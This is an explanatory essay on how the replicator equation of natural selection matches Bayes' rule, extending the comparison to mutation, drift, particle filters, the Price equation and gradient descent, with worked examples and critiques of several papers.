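# Natural selection as Bayesian inference, and what this says about evolution and machine learning

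## Bayes' rule and natural selection as the same equation

The replicator equation, the simplest mathematical model of natural selection, has the same form as Bayes' rule, which revises beliefs in the light of evidence. This is relevant to artificial intelligence because some people use what evolution produced in humans to reason about what training neural networks will produce. Developers train these networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves a model's parameters a small step in the direction that most reduces its error. If natural selection is itself a form of learning, the comparison between evolution and training may be more than a loose analogy, though how much more depends on what the two equations contain.

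### The two equations

A type is a kind of thing that makes copies of itself, such as a genotype. Its share is the fraction of the population that belongs to it, and its fitness is the average number of descendants per individual of the type. Suppose that type i has share xᵢ and fitness fᵢ. Over one generation the type grows by the factor fᵢ, while the population as a whole grows by the mean fitness f̄, the sum of xᵢfᵢ over all types. The type's new share is therefore

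xᵢ′ = xᵢ fᵢ / f̄

This is the discrete-time replicator equation, where each step is one generation. Types with above-average fitness grow as a share of the population, and those with below-average fitness shrink.

Bayes' rule concerns a list of rival hypotheses H₁, H₂ and so on, which between them exhaust the possibilities. Each has a prior, the probability P(Hᵢ) that it has before the evidence E comes in. Each also gives the evidence some probability P(E∣Hᵢ), which statisticians call the likelihood. The posterior, the probability of the hypothesis after the evidence, is

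P(Hᵢ∣E) = P(Hᵢ) P(E∣Hᵢ) / P(E)

where P(E) is the sum of P(Hᵢ)P(E∣Hᵢ) over all the hypotheses. Czégel, Zachar and Szathmáry (2019), in *Multilevel selection as Bayesian inference, major transitions in individuality as structure learning*, credit the observation that these are one equation to Marc Harper and Cosma Shalizi, who made it independently in 2009. Harper (2010), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, gives a dictionary for passing from one to the other:

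| Bayesian inference | Natural selection |
|---|---|
| Prior probabilities of the hypotheses | Shares of the types in this generation |
| Likelihood of the evidence under each hypothesis | Fitness of each type |
| Overall probability of the evidence, P(E) | Mean fitness |
| Posterior probabilities | Shares in the next generation |

Suppose a population has three types with shares 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and fitnesses 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Mean fitness is 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.16 = 0.41, so the new shares are about 0.244, 0.366 and 0.390. Now suppose three hypotheses about a coin have priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and put the chance of heads at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. If the coin lands heads once, the same arithmetic gives posteriors of about 0.244, 0.366 and 0.390.

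A second generation with the same fitnesses corresponds to a second head. Mean fitness rises to about 0.544, and the shares become 0.090, 0.336 and 0.574. After ten generations the third type, which began as the rarest, makes up nearly 99 percent of the population.

Multiplying every fitness by ten raises mean fitness to 4.1, but the first type's new share is still 0.5 × 2 / 4.1 = 0.244. The population roughly quadruples instead of shrinking by more than half, yet its composition changes in the same way because only relative fitness affects it. The correspondence between fitness and likelihood depends on this property, since a likelihood is a probability and cannot exceed 1, whereas an organism can leave eight offspring. In *Redefining Fitness*, Bettencourt, Grandison and Kemp (2025) therefore write fitness as a likelihood times a factor that depends only on the environment. This factor appears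 in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels.

### What happens when every hypothesis is wrong

In the blog post *Bayes < Darwin-Wallace*, Shalizi (2009) describes how he noticed the identity. In the spring of 2003 he heard the computer scientist Yoav Freund speak on model averaging, which predicts by a weighted vote among many models. Each model's weight fell exponentially with the number of errors it had made, and Shalizi wondered why. It occurred to him that a very large genetic algorithm, a program that copies the better candidate solutions and drops the worse, would produce such weights if errors lowered fitness and there was no mutation or crossover. The averaged prediction would then be a vote of the whole population. By the next day he had seen that the same argument works with the likelihood in place of the error count, and that Bayes' rule is the discrete replicator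 equation.

He put the idea aside because he had no use for it, then found one that summer. In *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, Shalizi (2009) studies where the posterior ends up when all the hypotheses are false and the observations depend on one another in complicated ways. In the evolutionary reading, a stream of data is a fluctuating environment. A hypothesis may have high fitness on one observation and low fitness on the next, and its long-run success depends on the product of these fitnesses, or equivalently on the average of their logarithms.

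What fixes that average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, also known as relative entropy. For two probability distributions p and q it is

D(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

which is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. Let h be the rate, per observation, at which the divergence of a hypothesis from the true process accumulates. Shalizi proved, under conditions on the prior, that the posterior density at a hypothesis shrinks exponentially, at a rate equal to its own h minus the smallest h available among the hypotheses. Long-run fitness is thus minus the relative entropy rate. The posterior concentrates where that fitness is highest, whether or not anything true lies there.

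For example, suppose the coin actually lands heads 60 percent of the time, so that all three hypotheses are wrong. Their divergences from the truth are about 0.382, 0.020 and 0.105 per toss. The fair-coin hypothesis is the closest to the truth, and the odds of its nearest rival against it shrink by about 8 percent per toss on average. Bettencourt and colleagues derive the biological counterpart, in which a type's long-run growth rate equals a term for the richness of the environment, minus a term for its unpredictability, minus the divergence between the environment's actual statistics and those the type is suited to. Only the divergence differs between types.

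The first version of Shalizi's argument implied that Bayesian updating always converges on the truth when the truth is among the hypotheses. That was too strong, because Persi Diaconis and David Freedman had already shown that a badly chosen prior can make it converge on the wrong model. Shalizi had mistakenly assumed that the data would count against every bad hypothesis reasonably quickly. One counterexample is the hypothesis that the first 13,127 observations will repeat forever in the same order. It fits everything seen so far perfectly, and no model that treats the process as noisy can match it until the data stop repeating and rule it out. By then, the list contains another hypothesis, which repeats the first 26,254 observations. A finite list eventually runs out of such hypotheses, but an infinite list can always supply another, so the posterior may never stop favoring them.

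Shalizi compares these hypotheses to bad habits, which have to seem like good ideas at first. The remedy, which he did not find until 2008, is to restrict the prior so that hypotheses whose likelihoods take long to settle start with exponentially little weight. The replicator equation has the same problem. Until conditions change, a type that has flourished by an accident of past conditions grows exactly as fast as one that has flourished for lasting reasons, so the outcome depends a good deal on how common each was at the start.

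Good predictions are also possible without a correct hypothesis. Shalizi works through a process that emits zeros and ones, with the ones always in blocks of even length. The hypotheses are Markov chains, models in which the next symbol depends on a fixed number of preceding symbols, and no such chain reproduces the pattern exactly. The posterior never settles on one chain, because a chain with a longer memory always does better. The averaged predictions become correct in the limit, even though the posterior remains wrong about whether the string 010 can occur.

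### Why Bayes is the special case

Bayesian updating is one kind of replicator dynamic, but not all natural selection is Bayesian updating, because fitness can be frequency-dependent, meaning that it changes with the mix of types in the population. For example, a rare colour pattern can protect its bearer because predators have learned to look for the common one. The likelihood a hypothesis assigns to data does not depend on how probable its rivals are. The hypothesis that a coin lands heads 80 percent of the time gives heads a probability of 0.8 whatever the probabilities of the other hypotheses. Harper and Shalizi both make this point, and Shalizi calls Bayes a "very limited special case".

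*A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics* (Akyıldız, 2017) fits frequency-dependent fitness into Bayes' rule by defining a likelihood that depends on the whole preceding distribution. The algebra works for any single step. But two observers with different priors would then assign different probabilities to the same data under the same hypothesis, so this quantity is not a likelihood in the ordinary sense.

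Iacovacci (2026), in *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference*, adds that the equation describes any proportional growth that is then rescaled to sum to one, and that many such systems have nothing to do with inference. For example, if savings accounts earn different interest rates, each account's share of the total is multiplied by its growth factor divided by the average growth factor. This matches the replicator equation, but nobody thinks the accounts are learning. Having this form is therefore weak evidence about what kind of process something is.

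### Stable mixtures of types

Harper's main theorem concerns a case that ordinary Bayesian updating does not include. It uses the continuous replicator equation, which one reaches by making the time steps very small:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − f̄)

Fitness is now a growth rate, so it corresponds to the logarithm of a likelihood. Pathiraja and Wacker (2025), in *Connections between sequential Bayesian inference and evolutionary dynamics*, show that if fitness is the log-likelihood, running this equation for one unit of time turns the prior into the exact posterior. They also study a version in which fitness depends on the population's mix, and its solution differs from the exact posterior.

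An evolutionarily stable state is a mix of types that resists invasion. Call it x̂. The formal condition is that at every nearby mix x, the sum of x̂ᵢfᵢ(x) exceeds the sum of xᵢfᵢ(x): individuals in the proportions x̂ would do better there, on average, than the population actually present. Harper proved that the divergence D(x̂‖x) falls as the population evolves near such a state, provided that every type is present in it. The proof takes one line. Only the shares x change with time, so the rate of change of the divergence is

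−Σ x̂ᵢ (dxᵢ/dt) / xᵢ = −Σ x̂ᵢ (fᵢ − f̄) = −(Σ x̂ᵢfᵢ − Σ xᵢfᵢ)

and the stability condition makes this negative. The converse holds too, so the falling divergence characterizes evolutionary stability. Harper treats the stable state as the counterpart of the true distribution in inference, and the divergence as information that the population has yet to gain.

A stable mixture of types requires frequency-dependent fitness. Types can coexist at equilibrium only if each has exactly the mean fitness. If fitnesses are fixed, the types must be exactly tied, and every other mix of them is then an equilibrium too, so nothing returns the population to its original mix after a disturbance. Without a tie, the fittest type takes over, as the third type did in the example. The parallel with inference is looser here than it looks, because the "truth" that the population approaches is an equilibrium that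 the population's own composition helps bring about.

A small example illustrates the theorem. Suppose type A, with share a, has fitness 1.6 − a, and type B always has fitness 1. The two are equally fit when a = 0.6, and this state is stable because A is fitter than B below this share and less fit above it. If a starts at 0.2, two generations of the discrete equation raise it to about 0.26 and then 0.32. The divergence from the stable state falls from 0.382 to 0.257 and then 0.166.

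Harper also states the theorem for the discrete equation with any positive fitnesses, but that claim is false in general. The proof applies Jensen's inequality (which relates the logarithm of an average to the average of the logarithms) in the wrong direction. If A's fitness is instead e raised to the power 10(0.6 − a), the state a = 0.6 is still evolutionarily stable by the definition, but a population at a = 0.55 overshoots to about 0.67 in one generation, and its divergence doubles from 0.005 to 0.010. The theorem does hold in continuous time, where populations cannot jump past the equilibrium.

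Frequency-dependent selection can still be ordinary Bayesian updating when fitness depends on the mix in a different population. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (Ruiz-Serra, Ay and Harré, 2026) considers this case in two-player games, where the other population is the opponents. If each strategy is a hypothesis that assigns a probability to each of the opponent's actions, and its payoff against an action is the logarithm of that probability, then its average payoff is an average log-likelihood. A shift in the opponents' behaviour changes fitness only by changing the evidence, while the predictions of each hypothesis stay the same.

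Some games have no such Bayesian reading under the standard payoffs. If one strategy does better than another whatever the opponent does, its probabilities would all have to be at least as high as the other's, and some higher, which is impossible because both sets must sum to one. For a player with two actions, the absence of such dominance is enough to guarantee a Bayesian reading. With three or more, it is necessary but not sufficient. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also examine payoffs that are linear in the logarithms of the opponent's probabilities, for which a Bayesian reading always exists. These payoffs have a serious drawback, however, because they reverse dominance. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, the dynamics then lead to mutual cooperation, and in a game where cooperation is the dominant choice they lead to mutual defection.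 The older point still holds in a narrower form. Dependence on another population's mix can sometimes count as a change in the evidence, but Bayes' rule does not allow a likelihood that itself varies with the prior.

The same arithmetic limits the proposal of Bettencourt and colleagues to define fitness as the probability that a type assigns to states of its environment. If one type leaves three descendants in both wet and dry years, and another leaves two in both, multiplying by a common factor cannot turn these numbers into probabilities that sum to one for each type. One could add a third kind of year that never occurs and suppose that the weaker type assigns some probability to it, but then describing fitness as prediction would explain nothing that the descendant counts don't already explain.

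### What the basic equation leaves out

The replicator equation changes the shares of existing types but cannot introduce new ones. Because each update multiplies a type's current share, a share of zero stays at zero, just as a hypothesis with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. In the first example, the type with fitness 0.8 takes over almost the whole population, but a type with fitness 0.9 never appears. Shalizi describes the equation as a model of half the mechanism that Darwin and Wallace found, the selective retention of what works. The other half is blind variation, which produces the types that selection acts on. The equation has no term for mutation or for chance differences in survival in a finite population.

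## Adding mutation, chance and a changing environment

Offspring do not always belong to their parent's type. The replicator-mutator equation allows for this by adding a step to the replicator equation. If Kⱼᵢ is the fraction of type j's offspring that turn out to be type i, the new share of type i is

xᵢ′ = Σⱼ xⱼ fⱼ Kⱼᵢ / f̄

Selection multiplies each type's share by its relative fitness, and mutation then moves a fixed fraction of each type into the others. Suppose two types have shares of 0.9 and 0.1 and fitnesses of 1 and 2. Selection changes the shares to 0.818 and 0.182. If 10 percent of each type's offspring then mutate into the other type, the shares become 0.755 and 0.245.

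No single Bayesian update with fixed likelihoods can reproduce this rule, because such an update multiplies the odds by the same factor whatever the starting shares. Here the odds of the fitter type rose by a factor of 2.9, although it is only twice as fit, and from equal shares they would have risen by a factor of 1.7. Mutation can also introduce an absent type, which Bayes' rule cannot do.

### Mutation as change in a hidden state

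Another Bayesian model, the hidden Markov model, does fit. It describes a state that can't be observed directly and that changes at random, with probabilities that depend only on its present value. Each step also yields an observation whose probability depends on the state. For example, a region may go through wet and dry spells that last several years. We see only whether each year is wet or dry, and a wet spell can include a dry year. To predict next year's spell, we apply Bayes' rule to this year's weather to update the probability that the current spell is wet, then allow for the chance that the spell ends.

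In *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics*, Akyıldız shows that the replicator-mutator equation carries out these two operations. The types are the possible states, fitness is the likelihood, and the mutation probabilities are the probabilities of moving from one state to another. The proportions of types after selection but before mutation are the probabilities of the current state, which statisticians call the filtering distribution, and mutation then turns these into a prediction of the next state.

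The translation also gives the model evidence, the probability that a model assigns to the entire run of observations. Akyıldız suggests using it to compare rival mutation mechanisms. The model evidence is the product of the mean fitnesses, because the probabilities of successive observations multiply, but his note uses their sum. For the three coin hypotheses of the previous section, the mean fitnesses over three heads are 0.41, 0.544 and 0.645. Their product, 0.144, is the correct probability of three heads, while their sum is 1.6, which cannot be a probability. In a population, the product is the factor by which the total number of individuals has grown.

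### Tracking and learning

Akyıldız argues that evolution under this equation is closer to tracking than to learning, where "learning" means estimating the parameters of a statistical model. His reason is that, under mild conditions, the effect of old observations on a filter's output shrinks exponentially fast. Suppose a second population starts with the fitter type at a share of 0.9 instead of 0.1. Under selection alone, the odds of the fitter type would remain 81 times higher in the second population. With 10 percent mutation each way, the fitter type makes up 82.0 percent of the first population and 82.2 percent of the second after ten generations. Its share levels off at about 82 percent because mutation keeps turning some of its offspring into the other type.

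Old evidence fades faster when the mutation rate is higher. Suppose two types are equally fit and 10 percent of each mutates into the other every generation. Any difference between two populations in their proportions of the types then halves in about three generations. At a mutation rate of one in 1,000, this takes about 350 generations. Iacovacci puts the rate for the whole genome of the bacterium *E. coli* at between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 per generation. At such rates, a population could retain traces of conditions from hundreds or thousands of generations earlier.

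Mutation mechanisms may also evolve, for instance if subgroups mutate in different ways and selection favours some of them. Akyıldız accepts that this would adjust the transition probabilities of the hidden Markov model, but he still calls it tracking because the population is adapting to current conditions. This seems inconsistent with his definition, since the transition probabilities are parameters of the model.

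Forgetting is also an advantage when the environment changes. Suppose one type has a fitness of 0.8 in wet years and 0.2 in dry years, and another type has the reverse. They start out equally common, and then there is a wet spell with sixteen wet years and four dry ones. Without mutation, the odds in favour of the wet-year type reach 4¹², or about 17 million to one. It then takes a dry spell with sixteen dry years and four wet ones to make the two types equally common again. With 10 percent mutation each way, the dry-year type never falls below 10 percent, so two dry years in a row are enough to make it the majority.

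If spells actually have a 10 percent chance of ending each year, the shares in the mutating population equal the probabilities that a well-informed forecaster would give to a wet or a dry spell next year. If the true figure is 1 percent, the shares equal the probabilities given by a forecaster who wrongly assumes 10 percent, and nothing in the equation makes the mutation rate match the environment. In this example, a matching rate brings faster long-run growth, because growth corresponds to model evidence, and on average no model gives the data a higher log-probability than the true one. Selection among lineages with different mutation rates could therefore favour a match. But the mutation rate also affects fitness in other ways, since many mutations are harmful whatever the weather.

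### Whether fitness is a forecast

In the weather example, each type's fitnesses in the two kinds of year add up to one, as the probabilities in a forecast must. The update does not need this condition, and Akyıldız notes that the likelihood in his equations need not be a probability density. But we can read each type as a forecast of the environment only if the condition holds, and the argument about growth and mutation rates relies on it. Biologically, the condition means that a type can do better in one environment only by doing worse in another.

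A factor common to all types cancels, so one can rescale the fitnesses separately for each environment. The question is whether some rescaling makes each type's fitnesses sum to one across environments. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove an exact criterion for games, which carries over if environments replace the opponent's actions. Such a rescaling exists only if no mixture of types does at least as well as another mixture in every environment and better in at least one.

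Suppose a wet-year specialist leaves four descendants in a wet year and one in a dry year, a dry-year specialist does the reverse, and a generalist leaves two in either. None of the three is better than another in both kinds of year. Yet an equal mixture of the specialists averages 2.5 descendants in each, so rescaling would work only if the generalist also left exactly 2.5. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that when there are more types than environments, randomly chosen fitnesses can almost never be rescaled in this way.

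Real populations contain types that do worse than others in every environment, such as those with a lethal mutation, and these also rule out a rescaling. The condition may come closer to holding once selection has removed these types. Whether it does depends on the biology of the particular organism and can't be determined from the equation.

*Thermodynamics + Natural Selection = Bayesian Inference* (Lloyd, 2025) describes a physical model that satisfies the condition by construction. Each organism extracts work from a system whose states occur with probabilities p. Its method would be optimal if the probabilities were q, so q is its implicit forecast. The energy it wastes is the temperature times the divergence D(p‖q), and this divergence also determines a hypothesis's long-run success in Bayesian updating. So if organisms reproduce in proportion to the work they extract, differences in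 their average growth match those between Bayesian hypotheses. But the model cannot represent a type that does better than its rivals in every state.

### Finite populations

The equations so far describe populations so large that chance averages out. *Fluctuation theorems and exact multi-allele fixation probabilities* states that the replicator-mutator equation holds only without genetic drift, the random effects of finite population size.

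When there is no drift, mutation is rare and selection is weak, the effects of mutation and selection add together, according to the same 2026 paper. Drift has no such regular effect because it has no fixed direction.

The standard model of drift is the Wright-Fisher model, in which a population of fixed size N replaces itself completely each generation. Each of the N offspring is a copy of a parent picked at random, with probability proportional to the parent's fitness, and the copy may then mutate. The probability that the parent belongs to type i is xᵢfᵢ/f̄, which is type i's new share in the replicator equation.

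Statisticians use a similar procedure, the particle filter, when a hidden Markov model is too large for exact calculation. They start with N guesses about the hidden state, called particles. When an observation arrives, they weight each particle by the likelihood of that observation. They then draw N new particles from the old ones with probability proportional to weight, so good guesses tend to be copied several times and bad ones dropped. Finally, they move each copy at random according to the transition probabilities. *Sequential Monte Carlo methods* (Lindsten, 2025) calls the basic version the bootstrap particle filter. The chance of drawing a given state is its share of the particles times its likelihood, divided by the average likelihood. This is the Wright-Fisher rule, and *Bayes and Darwin* (Czégel, Giaffar and colleagues, 2022) presents the two as equivalent algorithms.

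After one round of resampling, the expected shares equal the exact Bayesian posterior, but the actual shares vary around it. In a population of ten, with five individuals of each of two equally fit types, exact updating would leave the shares unchanged. Resampling gives five of each only about a quarter of the time, and if it is repeated, one type disappears after about 14 generations on average. This is equivalent to assigning probability 1 to one hypothesis without any evidence for it. Chance can also remove a fitter type. If one individual in a population of 100 is twice as fit as the others, it still has a 14 percent chance of leaving no offspring in the next generation.

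These fluctuations shrink with the square root of population size, so a population 100 times larger has fluctuations a tenth as big. Mutation also limits the damage, because it can bring back lost types, and old sampling errors fade along with old evidence. Repeated resampling causes another problem, which Lindsten discusses as path degeneracy. After enough rounds, all the particles descend from a few early ones, and the filter estimates the hidden state's distant past poorly. Engineers can reduce this problem with resampling schemes that add less randomness, an option that organisms do not have.

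From these equivalences, Czégel and colleagues suggest that the frequencies of types optimally encode the regularities of a changing environment and so predict future environments. Their argument does not rely on selection among groups or on an evolved capacity to produce useful variation. A summary from HUN-REN, the Hungarian research network behind the study, describes an adaptation goal that emerges at the population level. The weather example supports part of this, because the shares of the types contain information about recent years that no individual carries. Optimality is harder to justify, because it requires fitnesses that behave like likelihoods and a mutation rate that matches the environment. Even then, drift moves a small population away from the optimum.

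In their 2019 paper on multilevel selection, Czégel and colleagues extend the identity to populations divided into collectives. A collective's fitness is the average fitness of its members, which corresponds to the probability of the evidence under a broad hypothesis, averaged over its specific versions. The researchers compare the formation of new kinds of individual, such as multicellular organisms, to Bayesian model comparison, which ranks models by their average fit and so penalizes needless complexity. Selection favors a new level of organization if the units that join it have higher average fitness together than apart, but they do not model how a collective comes to act as a unit.

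### Inference with a wrong model

Pathiraja and Wacker prove the correspondence with hidden-state inference in continuous time, for traits that vary continuously. The hidden state drifts and fluctuates, and a stream of noisy measurements gives information about it. A trait's fitness falls with the square of the gap between the measurement it predicts and the actual measurement, which makes fitness a log-likelihood. They approximate the jagged noise in the measurements by short straight segments and show that, as the segments shrink, the solution of the replicator-mutator equation approaches that of the exact filtering equation. The proof requires the functions that govern the state and the measurements to be smooth and to grow no faster than linearly. It again assumes that mutation matches the environment, with traits changing in the same random way as the hidden state.

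They also examine what happens when the model is wrong, using a fitness function that depends on the population's average trait. In one numerical example, the hidden state has a constant drift that the model omits. If fitness doesn't depend on the average, giving the measurements more weight can minimize the error, but the population then becomes far too uniform, with a variance of about 0.05 when the actual mean squared error is about 1.1. If fitness also rewards individuals for differing from the average, the error is just as small and the variance equals it, so the spread of the population accurately measures uncertainty. In a second example, the best settings were almost those of the ordinary filter. Departing from Bayesian updating can therefore help when its assumptions are false, but how much it helps depends on the case.

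Csillag, Giaffar and colleagues (2025), in *From Bayes to Darwin*, ask the reverse question of whether a need for inference could produce evolution. Their simulation starts with pairs of units that pass information noisily between them for a few cycles, with no heredity and no accumulated improvements. They then select collectives of units for accurate Bayesian inference about environments made of many combinable parts. Darwinian evolution emerges inside the collectives and can preserve and improve complex combinations. The researchers hypothesize that something similar could explain rapid evolution among neural representations in brains. Because the simulation itself rewards accurate inference, it is evidence that such selection can produce a population of replicators that performs inference, but not that natural populations face such selection.

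### Mutation as a natural experiment

Iacovacci rejects the Bayesian reading of evolution. He objects that it covers only selection without mutation in infinite populations, and that many systems, such as the savings accounts, follow the replicator equation without inferring anything. He also thinks the Bayesian reading shares the faults of adaptationism, the tendency to explain traits as products of selection, because it ignores drift and the other non-adaptive forces that shape most molecular evolution.

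Iacovacci's objection about mutation is too strong as he words it. He cites Akyıldız as showing that the replicator-mutator equation is not a Bayesian update, which is true of a single update. But the same result identifies the equation with Bayesian prediction in a hidden Markov model, and Iacovacci himself splits it into an update followed by a random transition. Selection with mutation therefore still matches Bayesian inference about a changing state, though it doesn't match Bayes' rule alone. The objection about drift is more serious. A particle filter approximates a posterior, and its random departures from that posterior are errors. If drift accounts for most molecular change, most of that change corresponds to the filter's errors.

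In place of learning, Iacovacci proposes causal inference, with each mutation as a natural experiment on fitness. The parent serves as the control and the mutant offspring as the treated subject. They share an environment and nearly all their genes, so the difference in their fitness measures the effect of the mutation. This requires that mutations occur regardless of whether they help, and that one individual's mutation does not alter the fitness of others. For fixed fitnesses, he shows that mean fitness changes in one generation by

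Δf̄ = Var(f)/f̄ + E[fτ]/f̄

where Var(f) is the variance of fitness in the population, τ is the average change in fitness that mutation causes among a type's offspring, and E denotes the population average.

In the example with shares of 0.9 and 0.1, mean fitness rises from 1.1 to 1.245, with selection contributing 0.082 and mutation 0.064. Mutation helps here only because most parents belong to the less fit type. Once the fitter type reaches its equilibrium share of about 82 percent, selection adds 0.080 per generation and mutation removes the same amount. The less fit type still makes up 18 percent of the population, so Iacovacci's summary that selection retains the mutations that do no harm is too simple.

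He also argues that the Bayesian reading has no parallel to the error threshold, the mutation rate above which selection can no longer maintain the fittest type. But hidden Markov models have a rough one. If there were two types and half of each type's offspring mutated into the other, the shares would return to one half every generation, whatever selection had done. Similarly, if the kind of weather spell were chosen at random each year, past weather would not help predict it.

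Iacovacci extends the formula to frequency-dependent fitness and claims that its error vanishes as the mutation rate goes to zero. An error remains even without mutation, because selection alone changes the mix of types and therefore their fitnesses. In the earlier example, type A, with share a, has fitness 1.6 − a, and type B has fitness 1. Starting from a = 0.2 with no mutation, the formula predicts a rise in mean fitness of 0.024, but the actual rise is 0.008. The exact formula for fixed fitnesses is sound, but it assumes an infinite population, as does the Bayesian reading he criticizes.

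## From selection among types to gradient descent

Bayes' rule and the replicator equation both start with a list of alternatives and change the weight on each. Training a neural network usually starts with a single setting of its parameters instead. Each step of gradient descent replaces that setting with a slightly different one that had no weight before. So we cannot draw conclusions about gradient descent just because selection matches Bayesian updating, even where the match is exact. The usual way to connect selection to gradient descent is to track a population's average traits instead of the share of each type.

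### How selection moves an average

The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, splits the change in a population's average trait into two parts:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E[wΔz]

Here z is an individual's trait value, w is its fitness divided by mean fitness, and Δz is the average trait value of its offspring minus its own. The first part is due to selection and is positive when fitter individuals have higher values of the trait. The second is due to changes during transmission, such as mutation. Iacovacci's formula for mean fitness is the special case in which the trait is fitness itself.

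The covariance equals the variance of the trait times the slope of the straight line that best fits relative fitness against the trait. If the population is a narrow cloud of similar variants, this slope is close to the slope of log fitness at the average. If mutation also has no preferred direction, the second part is zero, which leaves

Δz̄ ≈ Var(z) × slope of log fitness

This is a step of gradient ascent, which is gradient descent with the sign reversed. The variance acts as the learning rate, which sets how far each step goes. Grimmer (2026) uses this derivation in *Direct From Darwin* to connect population genetics with the algorithms that train neural networks.

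A Gaussian example shows how good the approximation is. Suppose the trait follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance v, and fitness is a bell curve centred on 1 with variance 1. The slope of log fitness at 0 is 1, so a gradient step moves the mean by v. The exact update, by Bayes' rule or the replicator equation, moves it by v/(1+v).

| Variance v | Exact update | Gradient step |
|---|---|---|
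| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 3 |

With a variance of 3, the gradient step overshoots the peak and leaves the mean twice as far from it as before. The exact update stops short of the peak because it uses the whole fitness curve, while the gradient step uses only the slope at the mean. Grimmer's general formula for bell-shaped populations is a damped version of Newton's method, which takes smaller steps where the slope changes quickly.

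Selection without mutation also shrinks the variance, here from v to v/(1+v), so the next step is shorter. Starting from a variance of 0.01, the mean reaches 0.5 after 100 generations and 0.91 after 1,000. Gradient descent with a constant learning rate of 0.01 reaches 0.63 after 100 steps and more than 0.9999 after 1,000. A Bayesian would expect this slowdown, because each new observation counts for less against the evidence already gathered. Mutation can prevent the slowdown. If it adds about 0.0001 to the variance each generation, the variance stays at 0.01 and the learning rate stays nearly constant.

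With many traits, the population may vary a lot in one direction and very little in another. It cannot move in a direction where it has no variation, however steeply fitness rises that way, whereas plain gradient descent has no such limit.

### Mutation and selection as gradient steps

Selection can also approximate gradient descent without a population. In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) start with one network and repeatedly mutate it by adding small random numbers to all its parameters. They keep a mutation that lowers the error, and keep one that raises it with a probability that falls exponentially with the increase. They prove that for very small mutations this procedure is gradient descent plus random noise. In their simulations, the match also holds approximately for larger mutations, in both shallow and deep networks.

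A similar proof uses a model closer to biology. A parent has two offspring, an exact clone and a mutant, and the one that wins becomes the next parent. A greater fitness advantage never reduces the mutant's chance of winning. If the clone wins, the process repeats until a mutant wins, which completes one step. For tiny mutations, the fitness advantage depends only on the mutation's length and its angle to the gradient, the direction in which fitness rises fastest. A mutation that leans to one side of the gradient is as likely to arise and win as its mirror image, so sideways movements cancel on average. Uphill mutations win more often than equally steep downhill ones, so the average step points along the gradient.

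The proof assumes that fitness is a fixed function of the genome, that the genome is a fixed list of continuous numbers, and that mutations are vanishingly small and equally likely in every direction. It also assumes a population of one or two and no exchange of genes between lineages. Natural evolution violates all of these assumptions. Fitness changes with the environment and with the other organisms present, DNA is a discrete sequence that can grow or shrink, and some mutations are much more common than others. Real mutations have finite effects, populations are large, and many species reproduce sexually.

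A less fully worked-out extension of the proof covers a large population that exchanges genes. If everyone's descendants eventually mix, each mutation either spreads to the whole population or disappears, and the mutations that spread add up to a step that points uphill on average. The extension still assumes that the fitness function is fixed and that mutations are too small to affect one another's chances of spreading. It also assumes that the species does not split in two.

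Whether these results amount to an equivalence is disputed, partly because of step size. In gradient descent with a constant learning rate, a slope twice as steep gives a step twice as long. Suppose mutations of +0.01 and −0.01 are equally common, and a mutant's chance of winning is 0.5 plus its fitness advantage. With a slope of 2, the helpful mutant wins 52 percent of its contests and the harmful one 48 percent, so the average step among winning mutants is 0.0004. Doubling the slope doubles this average to 0.0008, as in gradient descent. But if the fitter individual always wins, the average is 0.01 whatever the slope. Whitelam and colleagues likewise find that their procedure has a constant learning rate when it sometimes accepts harmful changes, but that if it rejects all of them, the average step is the same length on gentle and steep slopes.

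The noise in gradient descent also differs from the mutations in the proof. Developers usually use stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the slope from a small batch of training examples, so its noise depends on the data. If each example pushes two parameters either both up or both down, the noise moves them together, even when the pushes average out to zero. In the proof, mutations would move them independently. Defenders of the proof reply that competition between organisms also samples from varied environments, and that a more detailed model could produce correlated noise. This is plausible, but the proof does not derive it.

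Critics add that the result holds only for tiny steps, whereas much of stochastic gradient descent's practical success comes from working with large ones. They also find the result unsurprising, because the model treats all directions alike except for the slope of fitness. The average step could therefore hardly point anywhere but along that slope, and almost any simple optimizer would pass the same test. Defenders answer that standard training algorithms already differ in how they set their steps, and that selection belongs to the same broad family of noisy gradient methods. The proof supports placing selection in that family, which is a weaker claim than equivalence. Whether the weaker claim is enough depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw, because methods with the same average direction can still produce different networks.

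### Frank's general law

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, goes further and derives a single formula for natural selection and most learning algorithms:

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

Δθ is the change in a network's parameters or a population's average traits. The force f is usually the slope of performance, and the metric M rescales it in each direction. The bias b covers other systematic changes, and ξ is noise that averages zero. Bayesian updating fits this form in the same way as selection. Adam, a standard algorithm for training neural networks, also has momentum, a tendency to continue in the direction of earlier steps.

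| Process | Metric | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Variances and covariances of the traits | Changes in transmission |
| Gradient descent | A constant | None |
| Newton's method | Inverse of the curvature | None |
| Adam | A separate scale for each parameter, based on past slopes | Momentum |

Frank says that at this level of generality the law is "simply a notational partition of change". One can split any change this way. For example, an algorithm that always moves in the direction that worsens performance fits the law, with a constant metric of 1 and a bias of minus twice the force. Fitting the law is therefore no evidence that two processes behave alike, or that either improves anything. The law is more useful for locating differences between processes. For instance, a population's metric comes from its existing variation, whereas an engineer can choose the metric of a training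 algorithm.

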